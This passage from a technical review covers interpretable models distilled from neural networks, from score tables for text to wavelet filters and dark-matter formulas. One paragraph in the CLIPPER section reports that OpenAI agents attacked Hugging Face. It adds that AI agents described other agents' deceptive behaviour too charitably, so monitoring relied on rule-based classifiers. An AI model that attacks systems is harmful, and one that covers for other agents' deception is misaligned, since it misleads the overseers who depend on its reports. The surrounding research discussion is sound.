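| Aug-Linear, fine-tuned BERT | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT itself | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-3, no training examples | 39.6 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 45.1 |
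| GPT-J, no training examples | 27.0 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 19.3 |

Aug-Linear closes a little under half of the average accuracy gap between word counts and fine-tuned BERT, but is still four to six percentage points less accurate than BERT. On financial news, it makes 3.6 times as many errors as BERT.

The gain depends heavily on fine-tuning. Using BERT without fine-tuning, the method did worse than word counts on three of the four datasets. The improvement therefore seems to come more from what BERT learned from the labels than from its general knowledge of language, which makes the method similar to distillation. The study used fine-tuned models that other people had published. If those models were trained on any of the test sentences, the scores of both BERT and Aug-Linear are too high.

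Singh and colleagues emphasise that Aug-Linear can beat GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, but this is weak evidence of how a table of scores would compare with a large model that works. GPT-J averaged 40.9% accuracy across the four datasets, against 37.5% for random guessing. They gave it only the text and a written instruction, with no labelled examples, and averaged its accuracy over three instructions, while Aug-Linear had learned from between 2,313 and 67,349 labelled texts. GPT-3, used in the same way, was slightly ahead of Aug-Linear on film reviews and far behind on the other two datasets.

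Combining the table with BERT gave a more useful result. When the table classified the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT classified the rest, average accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

Aug-Linear outperformed a BERT baseline in predicting brain activity. A volunteer listened to stories in a scanner, and the models used the preceding words to predict the response at 95,556 points in the brain. Aug-Linear's predictions correlated better with the measurements on average. The readable model generalised better than the network in this test, which covered only one person and 291 moments from one story.

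### Trees that look for groups of words

The companion method, Aug-Tree, improves a decision tree in which each split checks whether a text contains a certain phrase. The ordinary algorithm first picks the phrase that best separates the labels, such as "not good". Aug-Tree then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and tries adding them to the split one at a time, dropping any that make the separation worse on the training data. The final split might check whether the text contains "not good", "bad", "poor" or "dull".

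In the 2022 version, GPT-3 supplied about 83 distinct phrases per question, and on average fewer than one survived this screening. The trees still had a higher AUC than ordinary trees, at 0.680 compared with 0.574 on a two-label version of the emotion data and 0.673 compared with 0.636 on SST2.

A single Aug-Tree classified only 57.1% of SST2 reviews correctly, compared with 86.9% for Aug-Linear. A tree checks each review for a few phrases, and many reviews probably contain none of them.

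### What adding up scores cannot represent

A table of scores can handle "not bad" by storing the pair as one entry, but it cannot handle "Nobody who has seen this film would call it bad". The invented table above gives that sentence a score of 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4, or a 20% probability of being positive. The model would need an entry for the whole ten-word sentence, because "nobody" is the first word and "bad", the word it reverses, is the last.

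Some combinations of sentences defeat every possible table of short phrases. Consider a review that starts in one of two ways:

- "Anna loved it and Mark hated it."
- "Mark loved it and Anna hated it."

It then ends with either "I agree with Anna" or "I agree with Mark". After the first opening, the Anna ending makes the review positive and the Mark ending makes it negative, so the Anna ending must have the higher score. The second opening reverses this, so the Mark ending must have the higher score. An additive model gives each ending the same score after both openings, so no set of scores can classify all four reviews correctly.

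Trees can represent such combinations, since a later question can depend on an earlier answer. In the brain data, two points seemed to respond when "says" occurred with "me" or "you", though the words were not necessarily adjacent, and Aug-Tree predicted both points better than Aug-Linear. But a tree that covered the many ways sentences can affect each other would be too large to read.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their models miss some complex interactions. How much this matters depends on the task, because individual words usually reveal what a news report is about but less often reveal whether a critic liked a film. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) includes older results for fastText, which averages word vectors and applies a linear layer, so it also amounts to a table of scores. On R52, where the task is to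 sort news reports by topic, fastText scored 94.7% and BERT 94.3%. On SST2, where the task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, fastText scored 80.1% and BERT 94.0%.

### Language models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 and GPT-J are now a poor guide to what a language model can do without task-specific training. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) includes results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On Amazon data, GPT-4o-mini averaged 75.1% accuracy and a linear model of single words averaged 57.4%. On offensive language, the two were about level, at 78.2% and 79.0%, while RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached 87.8%. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap on tasks like the Amazon one is probably wider today.

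In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), a keyword rule found 45% of the news articles about uncertain economic policy, while the best language model found 82%. Language models given only the headlines did as well overall as the keyword rule did with full articles.

Word-weight models still score very well on some datasets. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.97 for a linear model that sorts life-science texts into four classes, one of them disinformation. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers had discussed "we", "she" and "my" as signs of colloquial language, but the model's weights showed that these words lowered a text's score for disinformation.

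A high score of this kind may reflect the dataset more than the model. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, points out that a high score on a dataset is no evidence of sophisticated inference if a simple word-weight model already gets nearly everything right. For instance, the words may reveal which outlet published an article, which would not help with articles from a new outlet.

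Language models have also become better at building readable classifiers. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a small Gemini model write rules as short pieces of code. In each round, their program, CLIPPER, shows the model a sample of labelled examples, chosen so that those the existing rules handle badly are more likely to appear. The model writes one rule, and the program tests it on all the training data and gives it a weight of roughly

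½ × log(p ÷ q),

where p and q are the weighted shares of positive and negative examples that the rule catches. A spam rule with p = 20% and q = 2% gets a weight of 1.15. To classify a new text, the program adds the weights of the matching rules to a default score and checks whether the total is positive. It doesn't call a language model at this stage.

On five datasets of spam and reviews, CLIPPER made substantially fewer errors than both SLIPPER, an older method with the same outer procedure, and the best of the other readable methods tested. Its rules can match text patterns that would be hard to find by trying combinations of words. On tabular data, where Kumar and colleagues report rule-set sizes, the median was between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the setting, which is few enough for a person to read in full, unlike a table of 100,000 phrases.

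Such rules can be worth using even when a language model could do the classifying. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages. Asking them to classify the messages directly would have been risky, because METR had found that the agents described other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

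Concept models, like the prototype networks in the section on digits, are only partly readable. Some concept models described in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) score a text on concepts stated in ordinary language, then predict the label from these scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the step from text to concepts is not explainable.

### A text generator with most weights set to zero

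All of these models choose among a few labels, whereas a model that generates text has to choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from thousands. Nobody has a short rule list that does this well. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make such a model easier to read by removing most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to write Python code.

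After each training step, their program keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also added a full table of how strongly each token predicts the next one, so that the few remaining weights didn't have to store this information.

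They then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, another program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything outside it frozen at its average value. The target was a loss of 0.15, roughly what a model gets if it always gives the right token a probability of 86%.

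Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on the training task of predicting code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

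A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. After reading this circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These circuits are small parts of a model that nobody can read as a whole. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Freezing nodes at their average is a fairly lenient test, and the circuits do not fully pass a stricter one that gives the nodes varied values from other texts.

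Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Better software could reduce this, but current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

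Readability therefore has very different drawbacks in the two kinds of text model. Aug-Linear loses four to six points of accuracy but needs far less computation than BERT to make predictions. The sparse transformer can match a dense model's loss, but only with an enormous amount of computing power, and it provides a readable account of only a few narrow behaviours.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between the two networks' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the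 dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary and tested only two such changes, both in a four-layer dense model.

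## Lensing maps and cell imaging: a distilled wavelet model that beat its teacher

Most of the distilled models so far were less accurate than their teachers. In *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021) report distilled models that were more accurate than their teachers on two scientific problems: estimating how much matter a simulated universe contains, and predicting whether a cell will succeed in taking in material from outside. For both, they used a neural network to shape a filter of only ten numbers, then built a simple predictor on that filter.

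### Counting peaks in maps of matter

Light from distant galaxies bends slightly as it passes matter on its way to us. Astronomers map this matter by measuring how the bending distorts the galaxies' apparent shapes. They use these weak lensing maps to estimate Ω_m, the density of matter in the universe, which is around 0.3 on the usual scale.

Networks can extract more information from the maps than traditional statistics can, but cosmologists have good reasons to want a readable method. They train the networks on simulations, so a network may rely on a flaw in the simulation software. *Machine learning uncovers new cosmological information* (2018) adds that nobody would trust a network's evidence against the standard account of dark energy without understanding where that evidence came from.

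Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2018), in *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, trained a network on simulated maps and looked at the first-layer filters of a similar network. One filter subtracted a pixel's surroundings from the pixel, and another measured slopes. This suggested that the network was using the steepness of the peaks in a map, whereas cosmologists usually counted peaks by height. Ribli and colleagues then built a new method based on peak steepness.

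1. Find every peak, meaning every pixel that is higher than its neighbours.
2. Apply a small filter around each peak to measure its steepness.
3. Count how many peaks fall into each range of steepness.
4. Compare these counts with the average counts for each simulated universe, and pick the universe that matches best.

The table gives typical errors in Ω_m on maps without noise, multiplied by 1,000.

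| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Earlier network by another group | 35.1 |
| Counting peaks by height | 11.2 |
| Ribli and colleagues' network | 5.5 |
| Counting peaks by steepness, best filter | 4.3 |

A readable method inspired by a network had beaten that network three years before wavelet distillation. Ribli and colleagues suggest that this kind of network cannot explicitly count how many values fall in each range, though such counting may be the best approach to this problem.

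The first two rows show why a readable model's win over a neural network should be treated with caution. The readable method, peak heights, was three times as accurate as the earlier network, but a better network then had half the error of peak heights.

### What a wavelet is

A wavelet is a short wave that rises, falls and dies out. To analyse a signal, a program measures how well the wavelet matches the signal at each position, then repeats this with stretched copies of the wavelet. Each copy has the form

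ψ_{j,n}(t) = 2^(−j/2) × ψ((t − 2^j × n) ÷ 2^j),

where ψ is the original wavelet, j sets the stretch and n the position. Multiplying a copy by the signal and adding up the products gives a number called a coefficient.

The simplest example, the Haar wavelet, compares neighbouring values. For the signal 4, 6, 10, 2, the averages of the two pairs are 5 and 6, and half the difference within each pair (first minus second) is −1 and 4. Doing the same with the two averages gives 5.5 and −0.5. We can rebuild the original signal exactly from 5.5, −0.5, −1 and 4; the first value, for example, is 5.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 4. The last coefficient is large because the signal drops sharply from 10 to 2.

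In practice, a program needs only two short filters. The low-pass filter h smooths the signal, the high-pass filter g picks out the detail, and the program then applies both again to the smoothed version. The second filter follows from the first:

g[n] = (−1)^n × h[N − 1 − n],

where N is the filter's length. Ha and colleagues use N = 10, so learning a wavelet means learning ten numbers. For a map, the program applies the filters along the rows and then along the columns.

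### How the teacher shapes the wavelet

The method requires knowing how much each coefficient affects the trained network's output, but the network takes pixels as input. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) solve this in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* by adding a step before the network that turns coefficients back into pixels. A program can then calculate how much the output would change if one coefficient changed slightly.

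Suppose a network takes a signal of four numbers and outputs the third minus the fourth. The output is sensitive to two of the four numbers, but to only one of the signal's four Haar wavelet coefficients, the one proportional to that difference. A wavelet that suits a network therefore concentrates the network's sensitivity in a few coefficients.

Training adjusts h to minimise the sum of three parts:

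- **Reconstruction.** This part is the average squared difference between the inputs and the versions rebuilt from their coefficients, so the wavelet cannot throw information away.
- **Valid wavelet.** The numbers in h should add up to √2 and their squares to 1, the numbers in g should add up to zero, and h should not overlap with copies of itself shifted by an even number of places. A further condition concerns the filter's frequencies. This part also includes λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most of them towards zero.
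- **Sparse attributions.** This part is γ times the sum of the absolute sensitivities. It is the only part that involves the teacher.

The third part works because a valid wavelet keeps the sum of the squared sensitivities fixed. In the Haar example, with the standard scaling, the squares sum to 2 for both the raw numbers and the coefficients. The absolute values sum to 2 for the raw numbers but only 1.4 for the coefficients, because only one coefficient has a nonzero sensitivity.

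This differs from the distillation in earlier sections because the student isn't trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The three parts don't use the true answers either. The researchers use those later, when they fit a predictor to the wavelet.

Ha and colleagues tested the method on simulated data whose answers depended on three coefficients of a known wavelet. They trained a network on the data, then tried to recover the wavelet. From two of three starting points, the recovered wavelet was almost identical to the true one. However, they chose λ and γ by comparing the results with the known wavelet, which nobody can do in a real problem.

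### The two tests

For the cosmology test, the researchers used 100,000 simulated maps, 10,000 from each of ten universes with different parameters, and tested on 10,000 maps. The teacher was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, changed only to accept one channel instead of three colours. They distilled a wavelet from the network, cut out the central 3 × 3 part of each of the wavelet's four two-dimensional filters, and used these parts in Ribli and colleagues' peak-counting method.

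The cell test concerns clathrin, a protein that coats a small pit in the cell's surface as the pit closes around material outside. If the cell succeeds in taking the material in, another protein, auxilin, arrives to help take the coat apart. The models predict the strength of the auxilin signal from a trace of 40 clathrin measurements over time. The dataset had 2,936 traces for training and 1,005 for testing. The teacher was an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. The student is a weighted sum of 30 numbers, the six largest wavelet coefficients at each of five scales. Because it uses only the largest coefficients, the exact timing of an event doesn't matter.

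The table gives the typical error in Ω_m, multiplied by 100. For the cell task, it gives R², the share of the variance in the auxilin signal that a model explains.

| Model | Cosmology: error (lower is better) | Cell: R² (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled wavelet | 1.029 | 0.262 |
| Network (teacher) | 1.156 | 0.237 |
| Wavelet learned without the teacher | 1.354 | 0.231 |
| Standard wavelet | 1.569 | 0.197 |
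| Hand-made slope filter | 1.259 | not tested |
| Hand-made "subtract the surroundings" filter | 1.369 | not tested |

In cosmology, the student's error was 11% lower than the teacher's. This gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test maps.

The cell result is less certain. Ha and colleagues report a 10% increase in R², which is a relative gain, with the student explaining 26.2% of the variance and the teacher 23.7%. The spread they report, 0.001, covers only five training runs of the student on the same data. With 1,005 test traces, each R² has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Much of that error may cancel because both models were tested on the same traces, but the paper gives no uncertainty for the difference.

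The student also takes 0.0002 seconds where the LSTM takes 0.0449, which would matter to a laboratory with many hours of video.

### Are the students readable?

The distilled model for cell imaging is easy to interpret. Its wavelet responds to a slow build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, the pattern biologists expect when a pit forms and its coat then falls apart. The prediction is a weighted sum, so a biologist can see which parts of a trace contributed most.

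The lensing student is harder to read than its parameter count suggests. A blog post, *Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations* (Ha, Singh and Yu, 2021), gives it nine fitted parameters, while the paper gives ten. Both figures cover only the filter. Peak counting also needs the average counts for every universe and a table of how those counts vary together. With 22 ranges of steepness, that comes to 275 numbers per universe for one filter, or 2,750 for all ten universes, and there are four filters. A cosmologist can still see that the filters are symmetric and recognise them as peak detectors like those already used in the field, but nobody could work out a prediction by hand.

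It is also unclear how well either student describes its teacher, because the wavelet paper does not measure this property, which Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) call descriptive accuracy in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. The wavelet paper attributes the build-up-and-drop pattern to the LSTM. However, the learned wavelets tended to detect edges for most reasonable values of λ and γ, so some of the pattern may come from the data or from the standard wavelet that training started with.

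### Where the gain came from

The rows without the teacher are the best evidence that the network contributed something. Removing the third part of the loss raised the cosmology error from 1.029 to 1.354 and lowered R² in the cell task from 0.262 to 0.231. In both tests, the wavelet then did worse than the network, so restricting the wavelet to peaks or large coefficients was not enough by itself to beat it.

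These rows do not prove that the student benefited from what the network had learned about the task. The sensitivity penalty might help simply by constraining the wavelet, whichever network supplies the sensitivities. Repeating the distillation with an untrained network would test this, but Ha and colleagues report no such control.

The student's form probably mattered too. Peak counting came from Ribli and colleagues, who had already found that it suited this problem better than their network. Taking the largest coefficients reflects the researchers' knowledge that a pit can close at any moment. With only 2,936 traces, the student's 30 weights probably had less variance than the network's thousands.

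In cosmology, peak counting has another advantage unrelated to wavelets. It always gives one of the ten universes as its answer, so its error is zero whenever that answer is correct. The network outputs a continuous value and has to learn from the data that only ten answers occur. If its errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every universe, rounding each output to the nearest of the ten values would cut its error from 1.156 to about 1.07, removing most of the student's lead. Rounding would help less, or even hurt, if the network has already learned to favour the ten values. This is easy to check, but the paper does not mention trying it.

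The hand-made filters were also at a disadvantage because they used the ranges of steepness that Ribli and colleagues had chosen for much sharper maps, while the researchers picked the wavelet's ranges using validation data. This tuning may explain part of the wavelet's lead over them.

A better teacher might have beaten the distilled model. Ha and colleagues claim to beat "state-of-the-art neural networks", but the only network in their cosmology table is the ResNet-18 they trained themselves. They did not run Ribli and colleagues' network on these maps, though that group had cut a network's error by a factor of six by changing its design. The teacher's score is also uncertain, because Ha and colleagues also give its R² as 0.92, which would imply an error of about 1.66 if the test maps were spread evenly over the ten universes. The 2020 paper reports the same R² for a ResNet-18 on the same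 data, so the 0.92 may come from an earlier measurement.

According to the blog post, the team had spent years building the LSTM, so carelessness is unlikely, though its single layer of 40 units is a modest network. Neither test includes a second network distilled from the first, which can also beat its teacher (see the section on digits).

### New universes and newer networks

Both tests used data from the same distribution as their training data, unlike the dark matter study in the next section. The cell researchers split their traces at random, and the lensing test used new maps of the same ten universes. An eleventh universe would be harder for the student. If its Ω_m were 0.36, the nearest values the student could choose would be 0.3355 and 0.3815, so the student's error would be at least 0.02, about twice its average in the test. The lensing researchers could have tested this, since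 the simulation project had 101 universes.

Real maps are also noisy, because galaxies have irregular shapes even without lensing. Ribli and colleagues found that the filters based on their network worked poorly with noise, and they had to replace them with a broader one. Without noise, counting peaks by height gave 2.6 times the error of counting them by steepness, but with noise like that in surveys of the time, it gave only 1.4 times. Ha and colleagues don't mention adding noise, so their small filters might have the same problem.

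Two newer papers also apply neural networks to lensing maps. *Vision Transformers for Cosmological Fields* (2025) uses transformers to estimate cosmological parameters from simulated maps. *Massive νs through the CNN lens* (2024) uses the same family of simulations as Ha and colleagues, but to study the mass of neutrinos. Results on different maps or different questions cannot be compared directly with the error of 1.029. The abstract of a 2023 talk, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks towards Trustworthiness*, repeats the claim that the wavelet method outperforms deep networks on both problems. It also says that the cosmology problem led to the method and calls the cell problem an external validation. The cell problem is therefore the more independent test, though its gain is smaller and less certain.

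Other teams could run the missing comparisons fairly easily. The method's software package, *adaptive wavelets*, accepts any pretrained model as an optional input, so a team could distil a wavelet model from a stronger network and test whether it still outperforms that network. The method is unlikely to help with text or DNA sequences, which lack the structure at several scales that wavelets describe.

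## Dark matter: a formula more accurate than its network on unseen data

On new data from the same source as the training data, the distilled wavelet models were more accurate than the networks they were distilled from. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, ran a harder test. They trained a neural network on a simulated universe with the densest regions left out, turned the network into a short formula, and tested both on those regions. The network's average error more than doubled there, while the formula's rose by only a tenth.

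The simulation follows dark matter, which makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Dark matter clumps into halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms stars and galaxies. The task was to predict the density around a halo from the properties of the halo and its neighbours.

### From a network to a formula

The method starts with a graph network, a type of neural network for objects that affect each other, such as planets or halos. For every pair of linked objects, a function g computes a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up the messages that reach an object, and a second function, f, turns the total and the object's own properties into a prediction:

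prediction for object i = f(properties of i, sum of g(i, j) over its neighbours j).

Both functions are small neural networks at first. Cranmer and colleagues replace them with formulas in four steps.

1. Train the network with messages of 100 numbers, and add a penalty for the total absolute size of these numbers. The penalty pushes most of them almost to zero.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of g on examples from the training data, and use symbolic regression to find a short formula that gives similar outputs. Do the same for f.
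3. Put the two formulas in place of g and f, which gives one formula for the whole prediction.
4. Fit the constants in this formula to the original data again, because each approximation has added some error.

The student therefore takes the shape of its formula from the teacher, but its constants from the true answers.

Splitting the network makes the formula search feasible. Suppose a program has to try a billion formulas to find f and another billion to find g. If it has only the final answers, it must try every f with every g, or 10¹⁸ combinations. If it also has the outputs of g, it can search for f and g separately, in two billion attempts. The original data don't include the outputs of g, but the trained network can supply them.

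Cranmer and colleagues checked that the network was necessary by running their search program, Eureqa, directly on data about six bodies that attract each other. The search returned meaningless formulas that fitted the data badly.

### Recovering a known force

Before trying the method on halos, the researchers tested it on simulated particles whose force laws they had chosen. In one case, two particles attract each other with a force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the distance r. The table shows some of the formulas that Eureqa found for one number in the message. m₂ is the mass of the other particle, and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical displacement. Complexity is the number of operations, constants and variables in a formula.

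| Formula | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| −34.8 Δx ÷ r² | 8 | 31.17 |
| −15.6 m₂ Δx ÷ r² | 10 | 7.93 |
| (10.7 Δy − 15.5 m₂ Δx) ÷ r² | 14 | 2.48 |
| (4.59 m₂ Δy − 15.5 m₂ Δx) ÷ r² | 16 | 0.47 |
| (4.55 m₂ Δy − 15.5 m₂ Δx) ÷ r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |

The researchers pick the formula with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per extra unit of complexity. This is the fourth formula, where the logarithm falls by 1.67 over two units. It is also correct, because it is a mixture of the horizontal and vertical parts of the true acceleration, m₂Δx ÷ r² and m₂Δy ÷ r².

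Such a mixture is to be expected, because forces on a particle add up and so do messages. If the network predicts acceleration correctly for any number of particles, f must turn a sum of messages into the sum of the corresponding forces, which only a linear function does. So if a message has as many numbers as the force has components, each number must be a linear mixture of those components.

The method did not always recover the law when Cranmer and colleagues tested it on four kinds of force in two and three dimensions, with four ways of training the network.

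| Messages | Laws recovered out of 8 |
|---|---|
| As many numbers as the force has components | 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their size | 6 |
| 100 numbers, penalty for differing from random noise | 4 |
| 100 numbers, no penalty | 0 |

The networks without a penalty often predicted motion about as well as the others. On two-dimensional springs, their error was 0.047, compared with 0.045 for networks with a penalty on message size. Accurate predictions therefore did not show that the messages contained a recognisable force. The approach that never failed requires the number of force components in advance, which nobody knows for an unknown law. For the halos, the researchers used the penalty on message size.

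Small messages can help the network itself generalise. In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of this work, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues trained networks on systems of four or six bodies and tested them on larger ones. Errors grew enormously when the messages had more numbers than the force had components, and much less when the messages were small. A well-restricted network may therefore provide some of the benefit that people credit to formulas.

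### The halo formula term by term

The quantity to predict is overdensity,

δ = (local density − average density) ÷ average density,

so a halo with δ = 0 has average surroundings and one with δ = 1 has surroundings twice as dense. The researchers used a single snapshot of one simulation, with 215,854 halos, and linked halos less than 50 units apart. A unit is about 3 million light years. After training, only one of the 100 numbers in each message still carried any information.

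With the fitted constants, the resulting formula is

δ = −0.156 + e ÷ (3.80 + 0.0809 × M),

e = sum over neighbours of (0.438 + Mⱼ) ÷ (7.06 + (15.5 × dⱼ)^20.3).

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass and dⱼ is its distance, all in rescaled units.

- The top of the fraction in e gives heavier neighbours more weight. The 0.438 gives every neighbour a little weight regardless of mass.
- The bottom of that fraction reduces the weight of distant neighbours. With a power of 20.3, it works almost like a cut-off. If a neighbour counts half as much at some distance as it would right next to the halo, it counts 89% as much when it is 10% closer and 13% as much when it is 10% further away.
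- Dividing by 3.80 + 0.0809 × M gives a heavier halo a lower prediction than a lighter one with the same neighbours.
- The −0.156 is the prediction for a halo with no neighbours nearby, about 16% below average density.

For example, a halo of mass 10 might have three close neighbours of masses 5, 10 and 20 (invented numbers). Then e = 36.3 ÷ 7.06 = 5.14, and δ = −0.156 + 5.14 ÷ 4.61 = 0.96, so the surroundings are almost twice as dense as average.

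The new formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the best formula the researchers designed by hand. The hand-designed formula adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 units and multiplies the total by a factor that depends on the halo's own mass. The new formula has seven constants instead of three, and its cut-off distance can be adjusted, so some of its advantage may come from having more freedom to fit the data.

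The researchers had smoothed the overdensity over a radius of 20 units before predicting it. Because the formula adds up mass only within a certain distance, it may largely be reconstructing that calculation from the halos alone.

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a scientific discovery. People must be able to follow the model's structure and to connect it with what their field already knows. The halo formula clearly meets the first requirement but only partly meets the second. Adding up nearby mass makes physical sense, but a larger halo mass lowers the prediction in this formula and raises it in the hand-designed one. Cranmer and colleagues leave a detailed interpretation to later work.

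Another version of the formula uses the halos' speeds instead of their masses, which would be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly. Its error of 0.120 was about the same as the hand-designed formula's.

### The test on hidden halos

For the main test, Cranmer and colleagues held out the 20% of halos with δ above 1. They trained a new network on the remaining 80%, extracted a formula from it and fitted the constants to the same 80%. The formula had the same form as before, with similar constants. The table gives the average absolute errors.

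| Model | Training halos | Hidden halos | Hidden ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 | 2.24 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 | 1.10 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the training halos but 37% lower on the hidden halos, so someone who compared the two only on the training halos would have chosen the network.

The network is still slightly more accurate across the whole simulation. Weighting the two groups of halos by group size gives an average error of 0.079 for the network and 0.083 for the formula. The formula is the better choice only for someone who cares particularly about the dense regions or expects most new cases to lie outside the training range.

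The formula also describes the network poorly in those regions. Their average errors differ by 0.053, so their predictions must differ by at least that much on average. The formula is more accurate there because it does not match the network closely.

### How far the result goes

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance in which halos were hidden, because there were some 43,000 of them. But they all come from one simulation, and the researchers report only one way of choosing which to hide. The result might have been different if they had hidden the emptiest regions or tested on a universe with different properties. They also do not report how much the errors vary when they retrain the network from a different starting point.

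The hidden halos were chosen by δ, the value being predicted, and not by an input such as mass, which may have put the network at a disadvantage. For example, if a group of halos with similar neighbours has true values of δ spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.4, only those between 0.8 and 1 stay in the training data. The best prediction for the group in training is then about 0.9, although its true average is 1.1. A flexible network can learn this distorted pattern near the cutoff. A formula with seven constants is less able to, because the same constants must also fit all the other halos.

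Some of the increase in the network's error from 0.0634 to 0.142 could be ordinary overfitting, although probably not most of it, because the training set is large. Checking this would require the network's error on unseen halos with δ below 1, which is missing. The hand-designed formula's error on the hidden halos is also missing. If that formula also kept its accuracy, the benefit would come from using any inflexible formula that adds up nearby mass, and the network would have contributed less to it.

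The problem also suited the method unusually well, because a graph network adds up contributions from neighbours, and the density around a halo is roughly a sum of contributions from nearby matter. Cranmer and colleagues say they chose the network's structure to match the problem. Their result is good evidence that a formula of the right form can outperform a network beyond the training data, but it is little help with problems where nobody has a good guess about the form.

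### The density of a whole universe

*A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues* (Shao, de Santi and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach to estimate Ω_m, the matter density that the lensing maps in the previous section also measure. The inputs were the positions and speeds of halos in small simulated volumes.

The researchers first had to shrink the network to replace it with only five formulas. Reducing its messages to two numbers, along with other simplifications, raised its average error from 5.6% to 6.4%. The formulas from the search had an error of 7.1%. The researchers then edited two of these formulas by hand to depend only on differences in speed between halos, which made them easier to interpret and lowered the error to 6.7%.

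They trained the models on simulations from one program and tested them on several others.

| Test data | Network | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| New halos, same simulation program | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Halos from other gravity programs | about 7% | about 8% |
| Halos identified by a different method | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Galaxies instead of halos | failed | 4.1% to 16.2%, after tuning |

For halos, the formulas were slightly less accurate than the network on average, but they did better in some cases at the edge of the training range, where the network's predictions were skewed.

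Shao and colleagues emphasise that the formulas worked on six sets of galaxy simulations while the network failed on all of them, but they had tuned only the formulas to the new data. Before tuning, the formulas' predictions were inaccurate too. The researchers corrected them by adjusting one constant, which scales the speeds, separately for each set. They chose its value by comparing predictions with the true matter densities. The network scales its inputs by the same constant, so they could have tuned it in the same way, but they report no such test.

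This kind of tuning is also a problem for real observations, because astronomers have only one universe and don't know its matter density in advance. Shao and colleagues leave how to set the constant to future work. When they cut volumes out of a larger simulation to mimic a real survey, they had to add a second fitted constant to remove a common offset, and the error was then about 11%.

### Cloud cover in climate models

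Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are often 50 to 100 km wide. A cell this size can be partly cloudy, so the model needs a rule that estimates cloud cover from the cell's average conditions. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2023) looks for such a rule in data from simulations with a grid of about 2.5 km, averaged over cells of about 80 km.

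The researchers fitted equations directly to the simulation data instead of distilling a network, and used networks only to choose the inputs. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever of 24 inputs most improved a network's predictions. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change in humidity with height. Symbolic regression on these five inputs and a few other settings produced about 600 equations. The researchers picked one that was accurate, readable and mostly consistent with physics.

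The equation has three parts:

cloud cover = A(humidity, temperature) + B(change in humidity with height) − 1 ÷ (water ÷ 1.16 + ice ÷ 0.31 + 1.06).

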